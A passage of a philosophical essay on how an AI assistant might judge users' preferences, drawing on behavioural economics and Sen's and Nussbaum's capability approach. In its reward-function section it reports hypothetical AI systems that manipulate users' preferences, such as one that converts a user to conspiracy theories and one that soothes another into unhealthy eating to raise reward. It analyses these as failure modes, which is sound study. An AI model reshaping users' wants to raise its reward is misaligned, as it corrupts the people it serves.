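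The rule can't rank options in a circle, at least if we know what she would pick from any set of options. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If we offered her all three, any choice would contradict one of those rankings, because each option has another ranked above it. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later survey of the approach, counts it as an advantage that the rule respects choice directly, without assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

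Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that "never overrules choice", so it gives an assistant no grounds to reject a choice. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Ben lifts the cap when he could have kept it, the criterion can't rank keeping it above lifting it. The same reasoning applies to every choice that anyone actually makes, including Ana's order.

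To get further, Bernheim and Rangel suggest deleting "suspect" choices before applying the rule. A choice is suspect if the person made it in conditions that impaired her ability to pay attention, process information or act as she wanted. If we delete what Ben chose at the casino's website tonight, only last month's request is left, and the rule favours the cap. If we instead decide he requested the cap in a panic after a bad week, we can delete that request and get the opposite result.

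Psychologists can supply evidence about impairment, for instance by testing how well people understand odds when they are excited, but someone still has to decide how much impairment disqualifies a choice. We can say that Ben couldn't carry out the course he wanted only if we already know which course that was. In Ana's case, deleting every order she placed while unaware of the interaction would leave no choices about the supplement, so the rule would have nothing to rank.

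### Two systems in one user

Online platforms face this problem because they see what users do but not whether they are glad of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model users with two conflicting systems, one impulsive and one that looks ahead. The platform in their model aims to make users better off but can observe only their engagement. In this model, some users have long sessions that do them very little good, and a platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit "cold turkey".

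Suppose Ben opens a video app to watch one video that is worth 10 to him, then keeps watching others on impulse. Each extra video reduces the visit's value by 1 because he loses sleep. If the app holds him for 5 extra videos, the visit is worth 5. After an update it holds him for 9, and the visit is worth 1. After another update it would hold him for 12, and the visit would be worth −2. Ben foresees this and deletes the app. His viewing rose from 6 videos to 10 and then fell to none.

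Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes, so a platform can't convert viewing time into welfare at a fixed rate. A sensible platform would also consider Ben's decision to delete the app, which is evidence that his viewing didn't provide. But each extra video was also his choice, and his impulsive side found it worth watching. We can call the long visits bad for him only if we judge them by the preferences of the side that looks ahead. The record of his behaviour includes the choices of both sides but doesn't show which side represents what Ben really prefers.

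### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification relies on a strange picture of people, in which an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences sits inside a shell of human psychology that distracts it, confuses its calculations and gets in the way of its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means finding out what the inner agent wanted. But behavioural economists offer no psychological account of how such an agent would arrive at its preferences. They assume that removing the errors will leave a complete and consistent set.

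To test this assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. Suppose this knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and following that feeling violates no principle of sound reasoning. His choices may therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do, in which case Joe has no hidden preference for the director to discover.

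Even if a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would be making up the ranking he adopted, and we would have no reason to say that Joe had held it all along.

Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and a defender of purification might identify the inner agent with the slow system. Infante and colleagues reply that the automatic system evolved first. If the reflective system developed later to support it, there is no obvious reason to expect the reflective system to produce a full set of consistent preferences on its own. They concede that a two-system model may reasonably represent a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Ben is fairly close to that description, so the objection is weaker in his case than in Joe's.

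They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Some energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to find the cheapest deal. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less for the same thing. Ana's case is similar, because we can use medical knowledge to determine which option serves her purpose. But Carla's options can't be ranked independently of how she sees them.

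Hausman, who defends purification as a way to measure welfare, denies that it requires an inner agent. He describes someone who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. Given her general concern, her regret and the known effects of sugar, we can say that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational, without needing a theory of hidden mental machinery. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

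Hausman's example is persuasive, but it uses the woman's regret and her general concern for her health as well as her choices, and nearly all of this evidence supports the same conclusion. If she also said, every time she ate a slice, that a life without cake would be a poor one, we would have to decide which of her attitudes to trust.

A defender could also define purified preferences as the ones a person would have if her attitudes were consistent, without mentioning any mental process. For example, if she wants an end and believes only one means will achieve it, she should intend to take that means. This definition doesn't rely on the inner agent, but a conflict between attitudes can usually be resolved in more than one way. Ben could become consistent by giving up gambling or by giving up his plan to stop, and consistency alone doesn't determine which he should give up.

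### Why should the distant view rule?

Economists formalize conflicts like the one between Ben's requests in models of present bias. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 1 to what happens today and 0.7 to anything later, however much later it is. If we offer her £100 today or £110 tomorrow, she compares 100 with 0.7 × 110 = 77 and takes the £100. If we offer her £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31 days, she compares 70 with 77 and prefers to wait.

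If we make the second offer on 1 June, the money is due on 1 or 2 July. She says she will wait, but when 1 July comes, she wants the £100. The sums and dates are the same, but the dates are now closer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't rank the two payments, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

What she prefers in June may not be what she really prefers. In its favour, she holds that preference on every day of June, abandons it only when the money is in reach, and treats the two dates alike while she holds it. But she has nothing to give up in June, and on 1 July she is the one who has to do without. A person who always followed the preference she held in advance might keep postponing her pleasures until she was too old to enjoy them.

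Comparing the strength of her two preferences does not settle what she really prefers. On 1 June, locking in the later payment is worth 77 − 70 = 7 to her, so if she foresees that she will change her mind, she would pay up to £7 that day to commit herself. On 1 July, getting out of the commitment is worth 100 − 77 = 23, so she would pay up to £23 that day to be released. An assistant that went by what she was willing to pay would sell her the commitment and then the release. She would pay so much for the release partly because of present bias, but we can give that amount less weight for this reason only if we have already decided that the bias is an error.

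Choosing in advance does not guarantee a calm judgement either, because how people feel when they choose can still affect what they pick. Infante and colleagues discuss a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

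The case for the distant view relies on a principle about how to live, for example that a person should care equally about all parts of her life. Most people would find this plausible, and some would apply it to Ben. But the factor of 0.7 describes the woman's choices equally well whether we call it a bias to correct or a taste for the present, so the principle can't come from her choices.

### Asking an assistant to refuse

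A person can try to settle the question by asking the AI in advance to refuse certain requests. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her some fast food. Ben's cap works in the same way. An advance request differs from an ordinary choice because it concerns which later choices the assistant should follow. If the assistant keeps the cap tonight, it is following Ben's instruction for requests like this one.

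But tonight's request is also about which requests to follow, since Ben is telling the assistant to ignore what he said last month. Usually the latest instruction takes priority. If he books a taxi for six and then changes it to seven, a taxi at six is no use to him. To give the earlier instruction priority, we have to accept that a person can make some of his later decisions in advance. There is a strong practical reason to accept this. Otherwise nobody could use an assistant to resist temptation, because a cap that Ben could remove just by asking would only remind him of his limit.

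How long the earlier instruction should hold depends on what Ben had in mind when he gave it. He set the cap to protect himself on evenings when he would want to gamble, so wanting to gamble tonight is not a new consideration. If he needed the money for an emergency vet's bill, he would have a reason he probably didn't consider when he set the cap. Similarly, Alice might recover her health, or she might finish a late shift when nothing else was open and go hungry if the assistant followed her request to the letter.

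Ben could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how the cap can be lifted, for example one day after he asks. He would then be deciding about tomorrow's gambling, with both the fun and the losses still ahead of him. The delay favours what he wants when he is planning over what he wants when he is tempted. But he chose it himself, and he can still remove the cap permanently if he wants to after a night's sleep.

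Carla has made no such request. But suppose that last year, in the week after a friend's accident, she had told her assistant never to book a ropeless climb. Her request today, made after months of thought, would be the calmer of the two, and an assistant that always followed the earlier instruction would follow the wrong one. Ben's cap has authority because he set it with evenings like this in mind, and the assistant can infer that only from what he said or from what it assumes about gambling.

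Later regret is an imperfect guide to what a person really prefers, because it depends partly on luck. If Ben will wish tomorrow that he had kept the cap, that seems a good reason to keep it tonight, but if he wins, he may be delighted that he played. Regret is an even worse guide for Carla. She will probably be glad she went if she survives, and she can't regret it if she dies, so a system that learned from how climbers felt afterwards would have data only from survivors.

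### Systems that change the preferences they serve

Another drawback of looking back is that by then the assistant may have changed what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant that its developers trained to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first request and helps her settle into eating badly without guilt. In the end Alice really is satisfied, although at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

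Most training methods assume that a single, fixed reward function describes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues instead let the function depend on her "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and let the AI's actions change that state. The same person can then score the same event differently at different times. The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every reward function she could come to have.

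In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this and score it at −100. But the first exposure turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them gets a total of zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so if it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

Few people would say this serves Bob's preferences. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, the system might give a child piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. So we can't tell from the scores alone whether a system has educated someone or corrupted them.

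Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a developer might give a system when people's preferences can change, and find problems with all of them.

| Whose scores the system tries to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
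| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on how she would have changed anyway |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence ruled out | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Some influence works at once, and the system is less capable |
| Those of one "correct" version of her | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
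| All those she could come to have, each of which must favour the system over inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

The corrections that economists and philosophers propose belong with the "correct" version in this table, where Carroll and colleagues also place Evans and colleagues' method of allowing for biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this goal if the developer picks a version that leads to good behaviour, but picking one requires a judgement about value. Even a good choice of version can lead to a bad result. In an example they adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if an assistant encouraged him and he became one, he would hate the life. Judged by the ambition he started with, the assistant should still keep him writing poetry.

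The last goal in the table avoids choosing between versions of a person by allowing only what none of them would object to. Last month's Ben and tonight's Ben disagree about the cap, so Ben's assistant would have to fall back on doing nothing, and it isn't clear what that means here. If we start from this evening, doing nothing leaves the cap on. Carroll and colleagues instead take as their baseline a world without the system, in which Ben would have no cap.

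*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that revealed preferences are not always independent evidence of people's welfare, because a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create or strengthen. If a gambling app has spent a year learning which offers bring Ben back, the app is partly responsible for his wish to play tonight, and that is a good reason to give the wish less weight.

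But it can't be a reason to discount every want that somebody else encouraged. Ben may have set his cap after seeing a charity's advertisement, and Carla probably learned to love climbing from other climbers. To treat the app's influence differently from theirs, an assistant needs a standard for which influences are legitimate. It might ask whether the app hid its methods, or whether Ben would have agreed to them. These are reasonable questions, but the assistant could not learn that they are the right ones from a longer record of what he clicked on.

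## Does the capability approach set a standard for people's ends?

A gambling app can change a person's desires within a year, and poverty can change them over a lifetime. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both took this as a reason not to judge how well someone's life is going by whether she gets what she wants. In their capability approach, they look instead at what she is really free to do and be. An assistant that used this approach could consider more than a record of choices. But Sen and Nussbaum also say they should not choose other people's ends, and their critics doubt that they can avoid doing so.

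### Learning to want less

An adaptive preference is one that deprivation or low expectations have shaped. In a passage that Ostapiuk quotes, Sen imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen doubts that anyone could think this person is doing well just because he is satisfied.

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes two women in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did the housework. She didn't complain about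 this or spend time wishing for something else, because she thought it could not change.

Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, and began protecting their food from flies. When someone asked what had changed most, they said they were cleaner now.

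The women in Andhra Pradesh were a little like Ana, because they lacked facts about their own health. Under a theory of informed preference, one could say that they would have wanted clean water if they had known more. Jayamma is a harder case for such a theory. She knew how heavy her work was and how little it paid, so more information about the kiln might not have changed what she wanted. According to Nussbaum, she had no sense that anyone was wronging her and did not even think of herself as a person with rights. Someone observing only her choices would have seen her turn up for work each morning without complaint.

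Outsiders can easily mistake a sincere preference for one adapted to circumstances. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, discusses Sen's example of a woman who rejects the value of education in a society that bans it for women. She may have talked herself out of wanting something she can't have, or she may mean it, and she would say the same thing in both cases. An outsider who assumes she doesn't mean it is being parochial.

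Nussbaum looks for a position between two extremes, subjective welfarism and what she calls platonism. Subjective welfarists count all existing preferences equally, so they have no objection to Jayamma's wages as long as Jayamma has none. A platonist thinks people's desires are irrelevant to what is good for them, and so wouldn't care what the women in Andhra Pradesh thought of the changes in their village. Nussbaum gives some weight to the fact that these women would not choose to live as they did before.

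This is better evidence than their earlier contentment, because they have now lived both ways, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to return to his old opinions either, once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. To explain why the programme improved the women's lives and the system did not improve Bob's, Nussbaum must have some idea of what people need to live well, and she says openly that the programme relied on one.

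### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being healthy or travelling to work. A capability is her real freedom to achieve a functioning. Sen uses a bicycle to show why he doesn't simply count what people own. A bicycle is useful for getting around, but people differ in how well they can use one, and it does little for someone who can't ride. Two people with equal possessions may therefore have very unequal freedom.

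Sen's best-known illustration compares a man who is fasting with a man who is starving. Both go without food, but the fasting man could eat if he chose. A similar comparison applies to climbing. Suppose a man on a poor island collects seabirds' eggs from the cliffs and climbs without a rope because he can't afford one.

| | What the person does | What the person could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting man | Goes without food | Eat |
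| Starving man | Goes without food | Nothing |
| Carla | Climbs without a rope | Climb with one, or stay at home in comfort |
| Egg collector | Climbs without a rope | Stay at home and go hungry |

If we looked only at functionings, we would rate the two men equally badly fed and the two climbers equally unsafe. The capability approach distinguishes the people in each pair by what else they could do. The egg collector may say that he doesn't mind the cliffs, much as Jayamma didn't mind her wages, but his contentment doesn't give him any more options.

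Someone who wants to help a man who does dangerous climbing for a living should buy him a rope or find him other work. Forbidding him to climb would remove the best of his bad options. Under the capability approach, the problem in this example is his limited options rather than his choice. This differs greatly from methods for correcting preferences, which are based on what he would want if he were thinking better.

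Jansson explains that Sen also uses the example of a person who fasts for religious or political reasons. This person gives up being well nourished for something he cares about more, and Sen thinks the freedom to do this is valuable. If welfare were measured only by nutrition, his fast would count as a failure.

Sen also cares how people come by their functionings. Ostapiuk describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which an oil-rich dictator supplies his subjects with food and excellent teachers. They live well, but Pettit says they have only "good functioning fortune", because none of this depends on what they decide. An assistant that quietly cancelled Ana's order every month would leave her in a similar position, because she would be healthy only as long as it kept managing her.

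Comparing people's freedom requires deciding which options matter. A new brand of toothpaste adds an option but hardly any freedom, and no one would count the possibility of being murdered among a person's opportunities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* defines the approach by its concern with people's capability to achieve the kind of lives they "have reason to value". Sen uses that phrase for what a person would still value after reasoned scrutiny. Much of the dispute about whether he sets a standard for people's ends is about who does the scrutinising.

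### Sen asks for reasons

Sen refuses to say which capabilities everyone has reason to value. In a passage Jansson quotes, he objects to "one predetermined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by a theorist" without public discussion, because it gives people no say in what it includes. He doesn't object to lists in general.

He asks people to examine their own values, with help from others, instead of giving them a list. He compares our view of society to our view of the sky. The sun and the moon look about the same size from the Earth, so a person with good eyesight may think they are the same size until she learns how far away they are. Someone who has known only one way of life can make a similar mistake, and people who have lived differently can tell her what she has been unable to see.

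As Jansson reads Sen, a preference passes this test if the person still endorses it after reflection and has some reason for doing so. It doesn't have to fit any particular idea of a good life. Sen doesn't assume that people will carry out the test properly, and he notes that they are often self-indulgent about matters that directly involve them.

Sen also points out that people rank their own preferences. Ostapiuk gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but would rather not want it. Such a "metaranking" can concern morality as well as health. For example, a man may prefer to eat meat but wish, for the animals' sake, that he did not. Thaler and Sunstein treat weakness of will mainly as a failure to do what is best for oneself, whereas Sen also considers people who fail to live up to their moral convictions.

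Gabriel lists Sen among the philosophers who think that rationality requires valid ends as well as effective means. The texts only partly support this. Sen does hold, against Hume, that people's goals should withstand scrutiny as well as be pursued efficiently. But "valid ends" suggests that reason will sort ends into good and bad ones in the same way for everybody. Sen deliberately leaves rationality undefined and opposes setting objective goals that everyone should strive for. Two people could scrutinise their lives equally carefully and come to value different things, and his test would not imply that either was mistaken. It therefore gives developers no set of valid ends to program into an AI.

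*Sen is not a capability theorist* (2015) argues that Sen did not define welfare by capability. If that is correct, he is even less likely to have meant his phrase to pick out the right ends.

### Nussbaum gives a list

Nussbaum thinks that political principles need more content than this. Her list has ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
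- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment to other people and things
- practical reason, which means forming an idea of the good and planning one's life
- belonging with others, on terms that allow for self-respect
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

Governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in all of these capabilities. The political goal is capability, not functioning, so someone who has a capability may decline to use it, as when a well-fed person fasts. Robeyns, a philosopher who also works on the approach, argues that a hermit should have the chance to join a community and an atheist the chance to practise a religion, and that both should be free to turn it down.

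Nussbaum does make exceptions. She thinks children should have to attend school, because they need an education to have real choices as adults. She accepts that governments regulate medicines, food and buildings, partly because people can't investigate every product themselves, and partly because she thinks health and safety are too basic to leave entirely to individual choice. She also thinks a government should treat people with dignity even if some would settle for less.

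The rules about medicines would help Ana, and anyone who accepts informed preferences can support them because people can't check everything. Nussbaum's other reason, that health is too basic to leave entirely to choice, is a judgement about ends. If she is right, health should count for something even for people who would rather have something else.

For the most part, though, her list sets out what a government owes people, not what people ought to do. Carla has the capabilities for a long life and for bodily health, and she is risking both. She could cite the list against a government that left her without medical care, but the government could not cite it in the same way against her climbing.

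Critics call the list elitist because it lets a theorist declare people's values wrong. According to Jansson, Nussbaum replies that people from different cultures could agree on the list and that it remains open to revision. Nussbaum derives the list from a philosophical argument but expects it to match, in many respects, what people would want if they were well informed. She concedes that her idea of choice is demanding and emphasises critical reasoning in a way that many people's lives do not reflect.

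She objects in return that Sen can't distinguish adaptive preferences from others without a list. If he leaves the matter to public discussion, the public may get it wrong, since many majorities have approved of terrible things. In the society that banned education for women, a long public debate among men might well have upheld the ban.

### Sugden's objection and Sen's reply

In 2006 the journal *Utilitas* published an exchange about whether Sen's approach leaves people free to want what they like. Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, compares Sen with Mill and finds the same tension in both. Both think freedom is an important part of well-being. They also think desires can adapt to circumstances, so what a person wants is not always a good guide to what is good for her. But if her desires are unreliable, it isn't obvious why freedom to act on them should make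 her better off.

On Sugden's reading, Sen values a person's freedom to choose what she has reason to desire, and wants a democratic process to judge collectively what that is. Mill values her freedom to act on whatever desires she has, provided everyone started with a fair share of resources. Mill therefore does not need a collective judgement about what is ultimately valuable in life, and Sugden sides with him. Ostapiuk describes the worry that experts, philosophers or officials will end up deciding which desires are rational.

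Suppose Carla's neighbours hold a long and fair debate about climbing without a rope, and conclude that nobody has reason to value it. If the worth of her freedom to climb that way depends on their conclusion, they could ban it without taking any valuable freedom away from her.

Sen replied in the same issue, in *Reason, Freedom and Well-Being*, that Sugden had misrepresented him. He denied claiming that theorists know better than the individual what is good for her. According to Ostapiuk, Sen mainly argued that he has proposed no definite list of functionings, that people remain free to choose their own path because he is concerned with capabilities, and that he had meant to connect capability with various freedoms, not with well-being itself.

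Sen's earlier work supports him. In 1985 he distinguished a person's freedom to achieve well-being from her "agency freedom", her freedom to pursue "whatever goals and values he or she regards as important", which need not be what others think she should value. The climb may do nothing for Carla's well-being, but losing the chance to make it would reduce her agency freedom.

Sen also argued that Mill's defence of freedom is weaker than it looks. He called a judgement "basic" if no change in the facts would lead a person to revise it. Mill was a utilitarian who thought freedom makes people happier in the long run, so on Sen's interpretation his support for freedom was not basic. If freedom turned out to make people miserable, Mill would have lost his reason for defending it. Sen wanted to value freedom for itself. This is a good criticism of Mill, but it doesn't answer Sugden's question, because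 two people can agree that freedom is valuable in itself and still disagree about who decides which freedoms matter.

Sen might distinguish what a society provides from what it permits. A town that can afford either a library or a climbing wall has to make some collective judgement about what its residents have reason to value. It can build the library without forbidding anyone to climb. Sugden's alternative is to share out resources fairly and let people buy what they want. But a person who uses a wheelchair needs more money than others to get around the same town, and the town can't work out a fair share for her without judging how important it is to get around. So Sugden may still need some such judgements. He would still be right that a judgement about what to fund gives nobody the authority to stop Carla.

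Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, concludes that the objection succeeds against a narrow reading of the capability approach but has less force against a broad reading that includes more of Sen's work. Sen himself criticises the approach on the narrow reading, because it leaves too little room for liberty.

Sen's other writings contain protections for liberty that don't depend on reasons. Qizilbash quotes one from Sen's work on social choice, the mathematical study of how a society could rank its options using its members' rankings. Sen's condition of minimal liberty requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of options, meaning that society should prefer whichever option in the pair that person prefers.

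If one of Carla's pairs is "Carla climbs" and "Carla stays at home", with everything else the same, her preference between them decides the matter, whether or not she has scrutinised it. But the condition doesn't determine which pairs belong to whom. A society could satisfy it by letting two people choose the colour of their own walls, so we need a further argument to show that the decision to make a dangerous climb belongs to the climber.

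Sugden also used Nussbaum's work as evidence for his case. Qizilbash thinks Sugden's main criticism is somewhat weaker when applied to Nussbaum, because she follows Mill in letting people act on any desires they have as long as they don't harm others. Qizilbash adds that Sen and Nussbaum both recognise the danger that worries Sugden, that someone will apply their ideas in an illiberal way.

### Is asking for reasons neutral?

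Even if Carla has the last word, Sen expects her to have thought about it. Jansson argues that this expectation is already a view about how people ought to live. Sen lets people decide what to value, but he has settled in advance that they should do so by reflecting, talking to others and finding reasons. No public discussion could have produced that requirement, because people have to accept it before the discussion begins. And if taking part requires capabilities such as critical thinking, then Sen must believe that there is at least a short list of capabilities everyone has reason to value.

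Jansson follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in defining perfectionism as the view that people ought to pursue an ideal whether or not they want it, or would want it in any circumstances, and regardless of any pleasure it brings. Jansson thinks personal autonomy is that ideal in Sen's theory.

Sen could reply that he means autonomy in a purely formal sense, which makes no demands on what people want. A smoker would be autonomous if, on reflection, she wants to want to smoke. Jansson doubts this reply would help. Sen would still be valuing reflection, and he would have to count people as autonomous even if they had fully accepted their own oppression, like the prisoner in the film *Life of Brian* who praises the Romans for torturing him. Sen worries about adaptive preferences because people can hold them sincerely. To find fault with the prisoner's preference, Sen has to look at the conditions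 that produced it, and then his idea of autonomy is no longer neutral.

Suppose Ana reads the warning about the interaction and orders the supplement anyway, because her grandmother took it all her life and told Ana to take it too. Ana has chosen to trust her grandmother, as people have always trusted elders, priests and holy books. If Sen requires her to have critical reasons of her own, he rules out one of the most common ways of deciding how to live. But if he accepts "my grandmother said so" as a reason, almost any choice will pass his test.

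Jansson's argument is strongest against the claim that scrutiny is completely neutral, but it doesn't show that Sen thinks a reflective life is better than a devout one. He may value scrutiny because it catches errors, just as someone can want a second medical opinion without thinking that a life full of them is ideal. This reply also has a drawback, because scrutiny can catch errors about ends only if people can be wrong about them.

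Jansson is sympathetic to Sen's procedure and thinks Sen could admit to some perfectionism without making his approach less appealing. That perfectionism would set a standard for how people hold their ends but do little to specify which ends they should hold.

### How far this is from nudging

Like Sen, Thaler and Sunstein judge people's preferences by the standard of reason, and Ostapiuk thinks the three have more in common than Sen would like. But Thaler and Sunstein think experts can find a person's purified preferences, and they treat goals such as better health and larger pensions as uncontroversial. Sen wants the person to do the reasoning, in conversation with others, and he doesn't know in advance where it will lead.

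They also differ about the value of choosing for oneself. Thaler and Sunstein like the example of satellite navigation, which gets a driver where she wants to go as quickly as possible. Ostapiuk points out that the example leaves out the satisfaction of finding one's own way. Sen thinks a person's part in shaping her own life has value even when someone else could have managed it better.

Ostapiuk concludes that paternalism is the rule in Thaler and Sunstein's approach and the exception in Sen's. The exceptions arise because Sen wants people to be able to achieve things as well as to be free from interference. He notes that a famine can happen without anyone violating a libertarian's rights. Starving people have nothing to choose between until somebody feeds them, so concern for their freedom is a reason to provide food.

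Some of Ostapiuk's cases go further. Most people would choose a smoke-free workplace, so a smoking ban can increase their freedom even if no one asks them, though smokers lose an option. But this is weak evidence of paternalism, because smoke harms coworkers and Mill could support the ban too. Ostapiuk's example of a restriction on unhealthy snacks is more worrying, because it reduces people's options for the sake of their own health. That seems inconsistent with valuing capability, though the philosopher Ian Carter has argued that even force might promote valuable functionings in the long run.

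Because the approach is so open, Ostapiuk finds some support in Sen's work for each of three readings of "reason to value", which he takes from Khader and Kosko. They give an assistant quite different advice:

| What a person has reason to value | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she decides she values | The supplement, until she learns of the interaction | Keeping the cap last month, lifting it tonight | The climb |
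| What she would value after reflection or public discussion | Her health, and so not this supplement | Probably the cap, if he still endorses his reasons for it | The climb, unless the public overrules her |
| What is objectively valuable | Her health | Depends on how gambling compares with what he loses | Depends on how achievement compares with safety |

Sen argues for the first of these readings, but he leans towards the second because he worries about adaptive preferences. On the second reading, the public could discuss an end and condemn it even if someone has thought it through and still holds it. On the objective reading, which Sen rejects, that end could be bad whatever the public concluded.

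### Putting the three choices to the test

Scrutiny works well for Ana's order, because she would cancel it as soon as somebody told her about the interaction. But in Sen's account the person scrutinises her own choices, so he gives the assistant a reason to tell her, but none to cancel the order without telling her. If she orders the supplement because she trusts her grandmother, the assistant can ask whether her grandmother took the same medicine, but it can't treat the trust itself as a mistake.

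Ben's metaranking can give the assistant a better reason to hold out than his earlier choice alone. Suppose he has said that he wishes he didn't want to gamble. He may still feel that way tonight when he asks for the cap to be removed. His request would then conflict with a wish he still has, as well as with what he wanted last month.

But he may have changed his mind about this too. He might say that he has thought it over and would rather be someone who enjoys an occasional bet than someone who needs software to control him. Scrutiny now supports lifting the cap if he has really reflected on it, but not if he is only looking for an excuse. Sen offers no test that an assistant could use at the time of the request to tell the difference.

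One of Sen's examples seems to support the cap. He describes an unconscious patient whose doctor follows the treatment preferences the patient has already expressed, although the doctor thinks this makes recovery less likely. Sen believes this respects the patient's liberty, even though the patient isn't choosing at the time. An assistant that keeps the cap also follows a preference expressed in advance, but Ben, unlike the patient, is awake and objecting.

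The idea of adaptive preference is of limited help with Ben, because a casino's offers influence him but are not a form of deprivation. If anything, they raise his expectations. The idea would apply more directly if Ben gambled because he was lonely and nothing else in his town was open in the evening. The natural remedy would then be to give him somewhere else to go, and an assistant might do more good by finding him a five-a-side team than by keeping the cap in place.

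Carla has thought about the climb for months and can give her reasons, as Sen asks. If she has taken her mother's grief into account and still wants to go, her choice passes Sen's test as Jansson reads it, though others might still reject it in a public discussion. She is giving up safety for something she values more, as the fasting man gives up food.

We could check whether Carla's love of danger is an adaptation to limited options by asking what else she is free to do. She has a rope in the cupboard and a comfortable home, so her case is very different from Jayamma's. Even if she climbed only because every other ambition was closed to her, the capability approach would be a reason to open up those ambitions, not to keep her off the cliff.

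## When does a capability-based account allow an assistant to override a competent adult?

Sen and Nussbaum wrote mainly about what societies owe their members, and said little about what an assistant may do to the person it works for. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the capability approach to that relationship. They give a formal model with conditions that an AI system's dealings with a person must meet to be morally permissible, and a separate test for paternalism towards a competent adult. They offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and don't intend developers to program it into a machine to automate compliance. But it is precise enough for us to work through Carla's trip with numbers.

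### What Carla could do and what she values

The model starts with a person's resources, such as money and information, her own characteristics, such as strong legs or the ability to read, and the society around her, with its roads, libraries and customs. How she uses her resources determines which combination of functionings she ends up with. London and Heidari use Q to mean the set of all combinations she could reach. For Carla, we can reduce Q to three ways of spending the next few years: climbing without a rope, climbing with one, or giving up climbing.

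Some of these options may leave a person below a basic minimum. London and Heidari think everyone is entitled to the means to form, pursue and revise a life plan, and they use Nussbaum's ten capabilities to describe those means. Q* is the part of Q in which the person reaches the threshold for every basic capability.

The model uses v, not Q*, to measure how well Carla's life is going from her own point of view. Here v stands for her well-informed, considered values, and it gives each option a separate score for each of her goals without adding the scores up. The model uses u for any other preferences she might act on, such as a sudden urge. Choosing by u does no harm when she is picking a pencil, but London and Heidari call it a breakdown in her agency when the choice is momentous and u differs from v.

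Finally, M is the set of options in Q that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. London and Heidari hold that it is up to Carla to choose among the options in M.

Suppose Carla's goals are climbing and family life. Safety matters here as a basic capability, with a threshold of 5.

| | Climbing | Family | Safety | In M? | In Q*? |
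|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb without a rope | 9 | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Climb with a rope | 6 | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Give up climbing | 1 | 6 | 9 | Yes | Yes |

Climbing without a rope beats climbing with one, because it is better for climbing and no worse for family. Neither climbing plan beats giving up, which is better for family, and giving up doesn't beat either climbing plan. Climbing without a rope is therefore in M, even though it is below the safety threshold. London and Heidari expect such cases to be unusual, since most people's plans depend on staying healthy and safe, but they allow for them.

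### Two limits on what an assistant may do

In this model, an interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. London and Heidari set two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet:

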